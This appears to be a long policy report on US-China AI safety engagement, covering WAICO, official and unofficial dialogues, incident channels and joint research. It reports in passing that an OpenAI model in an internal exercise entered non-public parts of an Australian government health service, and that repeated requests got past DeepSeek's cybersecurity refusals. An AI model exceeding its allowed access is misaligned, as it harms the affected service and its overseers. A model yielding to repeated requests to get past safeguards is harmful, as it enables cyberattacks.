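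CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting there on testing and standards. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. It is unclear whether any of the Americans worked for an AI company. Speakers at Concordia's own forum included Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson.

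CAICT had made the most practical offer about ten days earlier, at a United Nations summit in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an initiative in which CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. Methods are safer to share than benchmarks, so starting with methods would better test whether foreign organisations are willing to share.

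### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also used the 2026 conference to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July. The reported founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Serbia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives WAICO's main aim as helping countries of the Global South to develop AI. Any country may join. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

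Several analysts see WAICO as a rival bloc. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries from Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of getting poorer countries to build on Chinese technology. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes in the institute's *AI Under Heaven—01* that the members' weakness in AI is no reason to dismiss WAICO, because that weakness lets China set the agenda.

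The counterargument is that WAICO's programme closely resembles what the United Nations wants to fund, which is skills, data and affordable computing for developing countries. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference and wrote part of the Asia Society's account of it, agrees with the critics about Beijing's intentions but not about the work itself. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status at WAICO and join its technical discussions on evaluation standards.

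The word "bloc" also overstates how exclusive the membership is. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and was reportedly among the founders of WAICO three weeks later.

For safety research, the dispute matters less than either side implies. Few of WAICO's members build advanced models, so whether their scientists take part would not greatly change what Chinese and American researchers learn from each other. The danger is in standards, because China is outside the international network of safety institutes. If WAICO developed its own tests, a developer could face two sets of results that nobody had tried to reconcile. The chair's statement favours mutual recognition of standards, but WAICO has published no tests so far.

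### Does the engagement follow Western language?

If hostile language made these institutes withdraw, one would expect fewer events and foreign guests after each episode.

| Episode | What the institutes did next |
|---|---|
| The "AI War" advertisement, January 2025 | CnAISDA introduced itself to foreign institutes in Paris the next month |
| The American AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CnAISDA held its first large public session within days |
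| Anthropic's remark about "adversarial nations", September 2025 | Zeng Yi launched AIR Net with a co-chair from Cambridge University later that year |
| Anthropic's distillation accusations, February 2026 | Zeng chaired a discussion with more than 50 experts from around the world in March |
| Anthropic's paper on keeping China behind, May 2026 | American and British delegates attended CnAISDA's evening meeting in July |

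The March meeting was about a joint report on the risks of advanced AI (World Internet Conference, 2026). A month later, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua were the two Chinese scientists on Senator Sanders's panel. They accepted the invitation only weeks after the NeurIPS boycott, when Chinese colleagues were afraid even to submit a paper.

The table shows no sign of withdrawal, but it is a weak test. Organisers arrange such events months in advance, and a conference that the Chinese government wants to succeed will take place whatever Anthropic publishes. As with the joint statements, the people involved are also eminent, so their participation does not show whether junior researchers held back.

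CnAISDA's founding document says that countries want to cooperate on safety "despite geopolitical tensions". Fu Ying was more pessimistic in an article about the launch, writing that few people could see much promise while those tensions "cast a shadow over scientific collaboration". Andrew Yao told the 2026 evening meeting that isolation could not make AI safe. These statements concern the state of relations or exclusion in general, and none mentions a particular speech. Xiao Qian, whose centre at Tsinghua co-hosted the 2026 meeting, comes closest to blaming rhetoric itself when she argues that the race narrative increases mistrust.

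Graylin and colleagues rank the requests that Chinese contacts privately made to Graylin in Shanghai by how often and how strongly people made them. Removal from American sanctions and trade lists came first, followed by better access to advanced chip manufacturing. Politer language is not on the list. Graylin met many people from business, who would care most about trade, so safety researchers might have had different priorities.

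He also heard several people argue that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to cut corners. These speakers shared the suspicion that American safety talk is a pretext, but based it on chip controls. They had some reason to do so. Colville, a critic of Beijing's policy, also blames the weak safeguards of some Chinese models partly on those controls, because developers with too few chips put building models ahead of testing them.

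Xi made a similar complaint in his speech. AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reports that he objected to the "overstretching" of national security. The main examples are American restrictions on technology.

Other causes explain the growth in engagement at least as well as anything Westerners said. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, points out that Chinese leaders paid little attention to the dangers of advanced models while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing has more to fear from them and more foreign customers to reassure. Diplomacy towards developing countries is another motive. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026) that uncertainty over American controls on Claude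 had given China a chance to look like the steadier partner. The June order that cut off every foreign user probably helped China make that case more than any speech about China did.

The engagement also predates most of the rhetoric. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017. MIRI wants governments to restrain advanced AI, so it has a reason to choose hopeful quotations, but the dates are easy to check.

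If American hostility has had any effect, it may have changed whom the institutes work with rather than how much they work with foreign researchers. AIR Net has no member from an American university, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on trying to make models misbehave, which no American agency is known to have done. Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that other countries might be easier partners for CnAISDA. Their reasons included hawkish attitudes in both the United States and China, a proposed American law against joint AI research, and the academy's place on the Entity List. There is no good way to separate the effects of these factors. AIR Net is also a Belt and Road network, so it would have had few American members even without the hostility.

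### Beijing's own limits on contact

China restricts contact too. In the best-known case, Beijing reportedly advised its AI leaders in 2025, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing may have feared what travellers could reveal as much as how Americans would treat them. Chinese safety scientists have continued to meet Americans in Paris, London and Singapore, so the advice may have moved their conversations rather than ended them. But these meetings don't fully replace visits to American laboratories, where visitors can see how people work and can talk to junior staff, few of whom travel abroad for dialogues.

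The scientists also work in institutions that the Party controls. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that these goals seriously constrain what individual scientists and companies can do. A Tsinghua researcher who privately agrees to a joint test may therefore need permission that American colleagues cannot help them get.

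In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced AI models. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing model weights. China had introduced new export controls by October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. If Beijing later stopped laboratories from releasing weights, Western safety researchers would find Chinese models much harder to test.

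Some Chinese experts also attach conditions to cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), wants the two countries to exchange evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would refuse a framework that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange. Her warning is aimed mainly at Washington, but it would apply equally to the travel advice.

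### State messaging and technical work

Colville calls the Shanghai conference a "shopfront", where China presents its products and ideas about governance in terms foreigners can understand. The more serious criticism is that "safety" in China means, in practice, security and control of information, according to people close to its regulators who spoke to Graylin. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes research showing that political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. A foreign institute that agreed to recognise Chinese safety tests could end up endorsing a test of whether a model follows the Party's line.

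Triolo came back from the same conference more impressed and thought the Chinese idea of safety was beginning to widen. They probably differed because Graylin was describing regulators and commercial laboratories, which mostly treated safety as a matter of following government rules, while Triolo was writing about the specialist institutes. Graylin also noted that some of these institutes were paying more attention to loss of control.

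Their published work is the best answer to the charge of propaganda, because some of it is unflattering to Chinese industry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In August 2026 Concordia reported that its own measures of risk had risen several times over and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A body that existed only to praise Chinese AI would have little reason to publish either result. Tests for self-copying or deception, like those in the Shanghai framework, also do nothing to help a censor.

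This work has not always been persuasive or influential. Singer and colleagues found the quality of some Chinese evaluations unclear. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Some safeguards also remain weak. In July 2026 the British institute found that it could get past DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity tasks by repeating the request a few times.

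Foreign researchers can use the research without first deciding what Beijing's motives are. OpenCompass lets people repeat its comparisons, and anyone who distrusts a score for an open-weight model can download the model and check. Joint work requires more trust, especially where a Chinese partner decides which risks to test for. The data-leak test that Singapore and South Korea ran would be a reasonable first joint project, since Chinese and foreign researchers mean much the same thing by a leak.

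## Unofficial and official US-China talks on AI, 2019 to 2026

A Chinese scientist who needs permission for a joint test will probably get it more easily if the US and Chinese governments are discussing AI. Scholars and former officials from both countries have talked about AI and national security since 2019. The governments held one official meeting on AI in 2024 and none for the next two years. Official talks resumed in 2026 under an American president who describes AI as something to win. This sequence does not fit a simple account in which talks stop when language turns hostile and resume when it softens.

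### How an unofficial dialogue works

In mid-2026, R. David Edelman, who advised the Obama White House on technology, spoke with Ryan Hass of Brookings about his seven years of unofficial US-China talks. The talks were probably part of the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side at first, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. Neither represented a government, though both knew people who did.

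The other participants in such dialogues are typically academics, retired officers and people from think tanks or companies. They often work through an imagined crisis, such as an American AI system malfunctioning and disrupting a Chinese power grid. Each side explains how its own government would interpret the event, whom it would call and what it would want to hear. This can expose a misunderstanding that a general discussion of AI risk would miss, without anyone having to reveal how a real system works.

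Participants usually agree that they may repeat what they heard but not who said it, which gives them some protection from hostile rhetoric at home. A Chinese scholar can admit a weakness in Chinese policy, and an American can propose cooperation without drawing the kind of attack that followed Senator Sanders's public panel. But because the talks are private, outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, participants became more guarded after the distillation accusations.

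Ideas from unofficial talks reach governments mostly through former officials who describe the discussion to old colleagues, participants who take government jobs, and serving officials who sit in. This influence is hard to trace. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, publicly proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the American government expected the official talks to cover both. Its officials may have taken the ideas from the dialogue that her centre helps to run, but many other people were suggesting the same things.

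Edelman's seven years include the chip controls of 2022, the American plan for winning the AI race and a trade war. It is encouraging that a dialogue can outlast all of these, but if rhetoric had ended another dialogue early on, few people would be discussing it in 2026.

### The laboratories' private meetings

American companies have taken part in unofficial talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and China's large AI companies did not attend. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged both meetings. American, British and Chinese officials knew about them.

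The second meeting took place in the same month that Washington tightened its chip controls, so the new rules did not deter the participants. There is no public record of whether the meetings continued, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's later remark about "adversarial nations" ended these contacts. Anthropic did keep others, such as those at the 2026 Singapore meeting.

### The official talks of 2024

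Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation. Afterwards the American government said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments described the discussion as constructive.

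There was no second round, and neither government seems to have explained why. Several explanations are possible, and none depends on what Americans had said publicly about a race. The delegations had come with different complaints, and a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States was poorly matched with a specialist who wanted to discuss model testing. The American election followed six months later. As Dario Amodei understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest. A Chinese official might answer that Washington wanted to discuss safety but refused to discuss chips.

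The Biden administration chose its words about China with some care. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters in Peru in November 2024 that Biden had worked to manage competition "so that it doesn't veer into conflict" and to leave room for work on shared interests (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Biden was still in office for the first eight months of the two-year gap in talks, so harsh language cannot explain why the gap began. Such language may have helped prolong the gap after January 2025.

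In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached the only agreement of this period, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). At the same meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement, which is plausible, since nothing else official had happened on AI between the talks and the meeting. The agreement was also easy for the United States, which had made the same promise about its own weapons in 2022, so the new development was that China joined.

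The two governments have taken most of their official steps on AI close to some hostile act or statement.

| Meeting | What the governments did about AI | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Agreed to hold talks | Washington had tightened chip controls the month before |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Held the talks | Each side complained about the other's conduct |
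| Lima, November 2024 | Agreed on human control of nuclear weapons | Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to start a dialogue | Anthropic published its paper on keeping China behind |
| Washington, September 2026 | Planned an incident channel and further talks | American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Washington had tightened chip controls three days before |

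This pattern shows that officials can sign agreements while their governments quarrel. There has been no friendlier year for comparison, so we can't tell how much more they would have agreed to if relations had been better.

### From Beijing to New York

Chinese experts asked for official talks before the two governments resumed them. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

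Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He named "AI protocols", trade and investment as the three most important results of the visit. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda, with the two countries engaging in a "race to the top" on safety.

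Specialists were hopeful but cautious. A centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed uncertainty about what the new channels would deliver. Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York with their economic teams and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The officials who discussed AI were therefore also negotiating tariffs. There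 is no sign that anyone from CAISI or its Chinese counterpart took part.

### What the governments agreed in September

Accounts of the Washington summit later that week appear to contradict each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, says the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Most newspapers reported the next day that the two governments had agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue.

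The explanation is mostly timing. Kelly and colleagues last updated their article on the evening of 25 September, Greenwich time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared less than six hours later, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own summary on the 26th. But Kelly and colleagues' description is still defensible, because the governments issued separate statements and neither committed to anything beyond further contact.

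The American and Chinese statements agree on the essentials but differ in wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a way to communicate about AI incidents and a dialogue planned for November, and notes that the Chinese text was one page long and light on details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

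A disagreement over a forum's name could matter if it affects what the forum covers, but otherwise it matters little. A Chinese official might think an AI dialogue should cover deepfakes and ordinary chatbots, while an American might think a "super intelligence" dialogue is only for the most advanced models.

The incident channel is still mainly an intention. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what the other government should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that without shared criteria, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

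One incident shows how hard the criteria would be to write. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington would have had nothing to report to Beijing if the channel covered only serious harm, but the incident would qualify if the channel covered models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. A Chinese laboratory training similar agents could learn from the incident, but no Chinese system was involved, and OpenAI might not want the US government to describe the failure to a competitor's government.

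The second kind of channel would be the closest thing to an exchange of safety research that the two governments have discussed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could prevent even that.

### Did the November round take place?

As of early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the dialogue had held a separate round in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn. Her answer may simply reflect that the commerce ministry had handled the September session. As of 17 November the governments had still not announced a date.

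Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue. The White House had promised only a high-level "exchange" by November, and the presidents' conversation met that description, so either government could say that it had kept its promise. But a meeting that also covered tariffs, farm exports and Iran would have left little time to discuss methods of testing models.

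The most definite result was an understanding on military AI. Bessent's description of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is not quite consistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second version would allow an autonomous system to shoot down a single drone. Neither government has published a text that clarifies which version they agreed to.

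Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

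Brookings held an online discussion on 23 November about how the dialogue and the incident channel might proceed. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why the talks resumed

One explanation is alarm at the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. A month later the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The essay argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to govern the technology effectively. Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors also fits this explanation, because a criminal with such a model could attack banks or hospitals in either country.

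Zhao and Fu had asked for cooperation before Mythos became public, so Mythos did not create the Chinese interest. It could still have changed minds in Washington, or persuaded Chinese officials who had ignored the scholars.

A second explanation is that Americans felt far enough ahead to talk safely, as we would expect from Anthropic's argument about leads. Bessent sounded confident in November, when he told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. But the United States had been ahead throughout the two years without talks, so the lead alone cannot explain why the talks resumed. The lead may even have limited them. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

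The third explanation is that the presidents were meeting and needed things to agree on. Each official step since 2023 either took place at a meeting between the two presidents or followed from one. A dialogue on AI suits these meetings because both leaders can announce it without making concessions on tariffs or chips. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his standing. If they are right, Xi had a reason to keep the meetings going regardless of what Americans said about China.

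However, a summit alone is not enough to start an AI dialogue, since none came of Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea in October 2025. Mythos was released between that meeting and the one in Beijing seven months later, but relations also improved generally in that period, after the trade war. Most likely, the summits determined when the governments would talk, while fear of cyberattacks helped put AI on the agenda and shaped what Bessent wanted to discuss.

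This makes the official channel rather fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente. A trade dispute over soybeans could end the talks on AI even if nobody had said anything hostile about AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the plans for working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability last. If specialists met regularly, the dialogue would depend less on how the presidents got along, but there is no public sign of such meetings yet.

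### How Bessent defended talking to a competitor

Bessent continued to use the language of competition. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He also said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted to show that the two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", and he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

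Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, he was more explicit about where competition applied. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

This works well for weapons, because neither country loses customers by promising that a person will approve an attack. It works less well for testing models, the subject that matters most to safety researchers. Careful testing delays a release, and a company in a race will see every week of delay as a disadvantage. A government that shares its best tests also shows the other side what it can measure. Bessent put testing on the agenda anyway, which suggests that competitive language does not necessarily keep it off.

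Some former American officials have defended the talks on more hawkish grounds. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports their view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading sceptical senators, but it could reduce what Chinese participants share. If Americans defend the dialogue as a way of finding China's weak points, Chinese specialists have a reason to say less in it, and their superiors have a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

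### What Chinese scholars say about the language

Concordia AI collected essays that Chinese scholars published around the May summit, and two of them bear directly on rhetoric.

Xiao Qian argues that the race narrative breeds mistrust and makes cooperation look like a concession. She adds that it hides how much each country's AI depends on work done in the other, and that it gives developers incentives that conflict with safety. Mistrust would matter most in the kind of accident she describes, in which a malfunctioning system looks like a deliberate attack. A government that believes its rival is trying to win at any cost will be slower to accept that the event was a mistake.

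Xiao considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work where both countries clearly face the same risk. Besides the exchanges on evaluation and incidents, she proposes joint or parallel exercises and a dialogue on terminology. She does not ask Americans to change their language first, so all of this could begin while American politicians still talk about a race.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more worried about what the language permits governments to do. She warns that AI security could become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting scientific exchange, open-source models, cloud services and the movement of talent. She also describes a paradox in which each side seeks security through a technological lead and both end up less secure. She wants cooperation to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and open to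 poorer countries.

Xiao thinks rhetoric makes people distrust each other, and Cai thinks it helps governments justify restrictions. Cai's claim is easier to check, because restrictions leave a written record. The NeurIPS affair is only a partial example, because nobody involved invoked AI security.

Their testimony deserves weight because both work on these questions full time and know Chinese participants in such exchanges. But neither names a meeting cancelled or a paper withheld because of an American speech. Their criticism also agrees with official policy, which makes it safe to publish in China. China News Service reported that on 16 November Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and forming closed, exclusive circles. She was answering a question about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries, so she was criticizing the agreement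 rather than anyone's wording.

Other Chinese contributors wrote about the agenda and hardly mentioned language. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed methods for assessing risk. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines. The Shenzhen understanding instead extended the principle to major military operations in general, and left out the risk assessment methods Sun had asked for.

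### Safety without trust, and the price of a promise

One response to mistrust is to choose work that does not require trust. This is the appeal of Matt Sheehan's "safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI systems safer for its own reasons and shares what it has learned when doing so has few drawbacks. For example, if an American laboratory publishes a way to stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a web page, a Chinese developer can test it on its own model without trusting the Americans' intentions, and neither side has to inspect the other.

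Hostile language should do relatively little damage to this kind of exchange. Z.ai's changes after the American assessment of GLM-5.2 may be an example, though the company had other reasons for them. Xiao's suggestion of parallel exercises follows the same logic, since a team in Beijing and a team in Washington could each work through the same imagined accident and then compare notes.

Working in parallel does nothing to slow a race, because each side still has to wonder whether the other is taking the same precautions. It also cannot replace an incident channel, which is useful only if the government that receives a warning believes it. Xiao's worry about mistrust matters most for slowing a race and running an incident channel, and the governments have now taken on both tasks.

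American hawks worry instead that Washington might loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises about safety. Chip deliveries are much easier to verify than a promise to test models carefully, and China would keep the chips if it broke that promise. Placing the AI dialogue inside trade talks makes such a bargain easier to imagine, since the same officials are already trading concessions. Some of the people Alvin Wang Graylin met in Shanghai had in effect argued for it by linking safety to computing power. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, similarly advised that arms sales to Taiwan should never become bargaining leverage with Beijing.

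There was little sign of such a trade in 2026. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Xi went ahead with the military understanding anyway. The agreements so far have required so little that neither side had to offer concessions to get them. Letting foreign inspectors check a model before its release would be a much bigger concession for Beijing, and Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return.

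## Joint US-Chinese papers, and what caused their decline

The American and Chinese governments have met only a few times to discuss AI, but researchers in the two countries write thousands of AI papers together every year. Databases record where each author works, so anyone can count joint papers going back decades. Most counts show that the number grew until about 2019, then levelled off or fell. Economists have also compared scientists who were more exposed to American pressure with those who were less exposed, which gives better evidence about causes than any single episode since 2023.

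### When joint papers peaked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science database. They describe 2017 to 2021 as a period of "peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain" and the period since 2022 as one of "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China, their study puts the peak of US-Chinese collaboration in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues believe that political interventions and industrial strategy increasingly determine who works with whom, but describing a network over time makes it easier to establish when a change happened than why.

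The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found the same peak in a separate count covering critical technologies in general. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (The Strategist, 2025), it presents the fall as a sign that policies to protect research in democracies are having an effect.

Estimates differ on whether the number of joint AI papers rose or fell just after the peak. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, reported a Stanford University estimate of about 9,660 in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020. But according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), Stanford's 2023 report found that the number grew by 2.1% between those years, the slowest growth since 2010. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put the growth at about 3%, while joint papers in other fields were falling. Stanford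 HAI reported that Ray Perrault, who works on Stanford's reports, had said an earlier dip might only reflect a lag in the data. A small drop in the latest year of any such series is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

The later decline is better supported. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that the share of international papers in machine learning fell from 2020 to 2024, and links the fall to a reduction in US-Chinese work. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports that China was still the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union in data up to 2024. These findings are compatible, since the US-Chinese partnership could have shrunk and still been the strongest.

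The number of joint papers also makes the partnership look closer than it is, because two countries that publish so much would have many even if their scientists chose partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares three decades of actual co-authorships and citations with random ones and finds that the United States and China have long diverged in both.

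### Joint papers on AI safety

Nobody seems to have published an up-to-date yearly count of joint papers on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues come closest. They found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers and stayed there through 2022, the last year with complete data. This makes a collapse before 2023 unlikely, but the number of papers could have fallen without changing the ranking.

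The Emerging Technology Observatory counts each country's AI safety articles but doesn't separate the joint ones. From 2019 to 2024, it found 11,829 articles with an American author (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with a Chinese author (12%). Yearly output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China.

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research very broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety, security and related concerns, so alignment and evaluation research must be a small part of the total. The results are estimates and leave out work published only in Chinese. Concordia AI's database has a narrower scope, safety research on the most advanced models, but it selects papers for a substantial Chinese contribution and does not look for American co-authors.

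Chinese output in 2024 was about 4.65 times that of 2019, so joint safety papers would have had to grow by the same factor to keep their share of it. If they only doubled, their share would have fallen by more than half, and a critic could present that as a retreat from cooperation.

### Growth in China, the pandemic and politics

Much of the wider decline may also have happened because Chinese researchers needed foreign partners less as Chinese science grew. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that, between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 fields examined. The share fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, where security rules would be expected to have the most effect.

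The movement of researchers may also help explain the decline in joint papers. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that 41% of the top AI researchers in one study worked in China in 2025, up from 27% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. Two Chinese scientists who would once have written a joint paper from Beijing and Boston may now both work in Beijing. But according to the study, tighter American visa rules are one reason more Chinese researchers stay in China, so the growth of China's research workforce is not entirely separate from politics.

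Something specific to the United States evidently contributed to the decline. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) found that the American share of co-authors on Chinese papers fell sharply from 2018, while the European share had risen steadily since 2005. Chinese growth alone should have reduced cooperation with Europe too, as should the pandemic, since China closed its borders to Europeans as well. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also concludes that political tension had more influence than the pandemic on a sharp drop in joint US-Chinese papers across all sciences in 2021.

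### The China Initiative

The most obvious possible cause of the decline is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 until 2022. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites a tally of only 77 cases. Few involved charges of economic espionage, the initiative's official target, and many involved scientists who had taken US federal money without disclosing all their Chinese posts and income.

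Aghion and colleagues measured its effect on scientists in China. They compared 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

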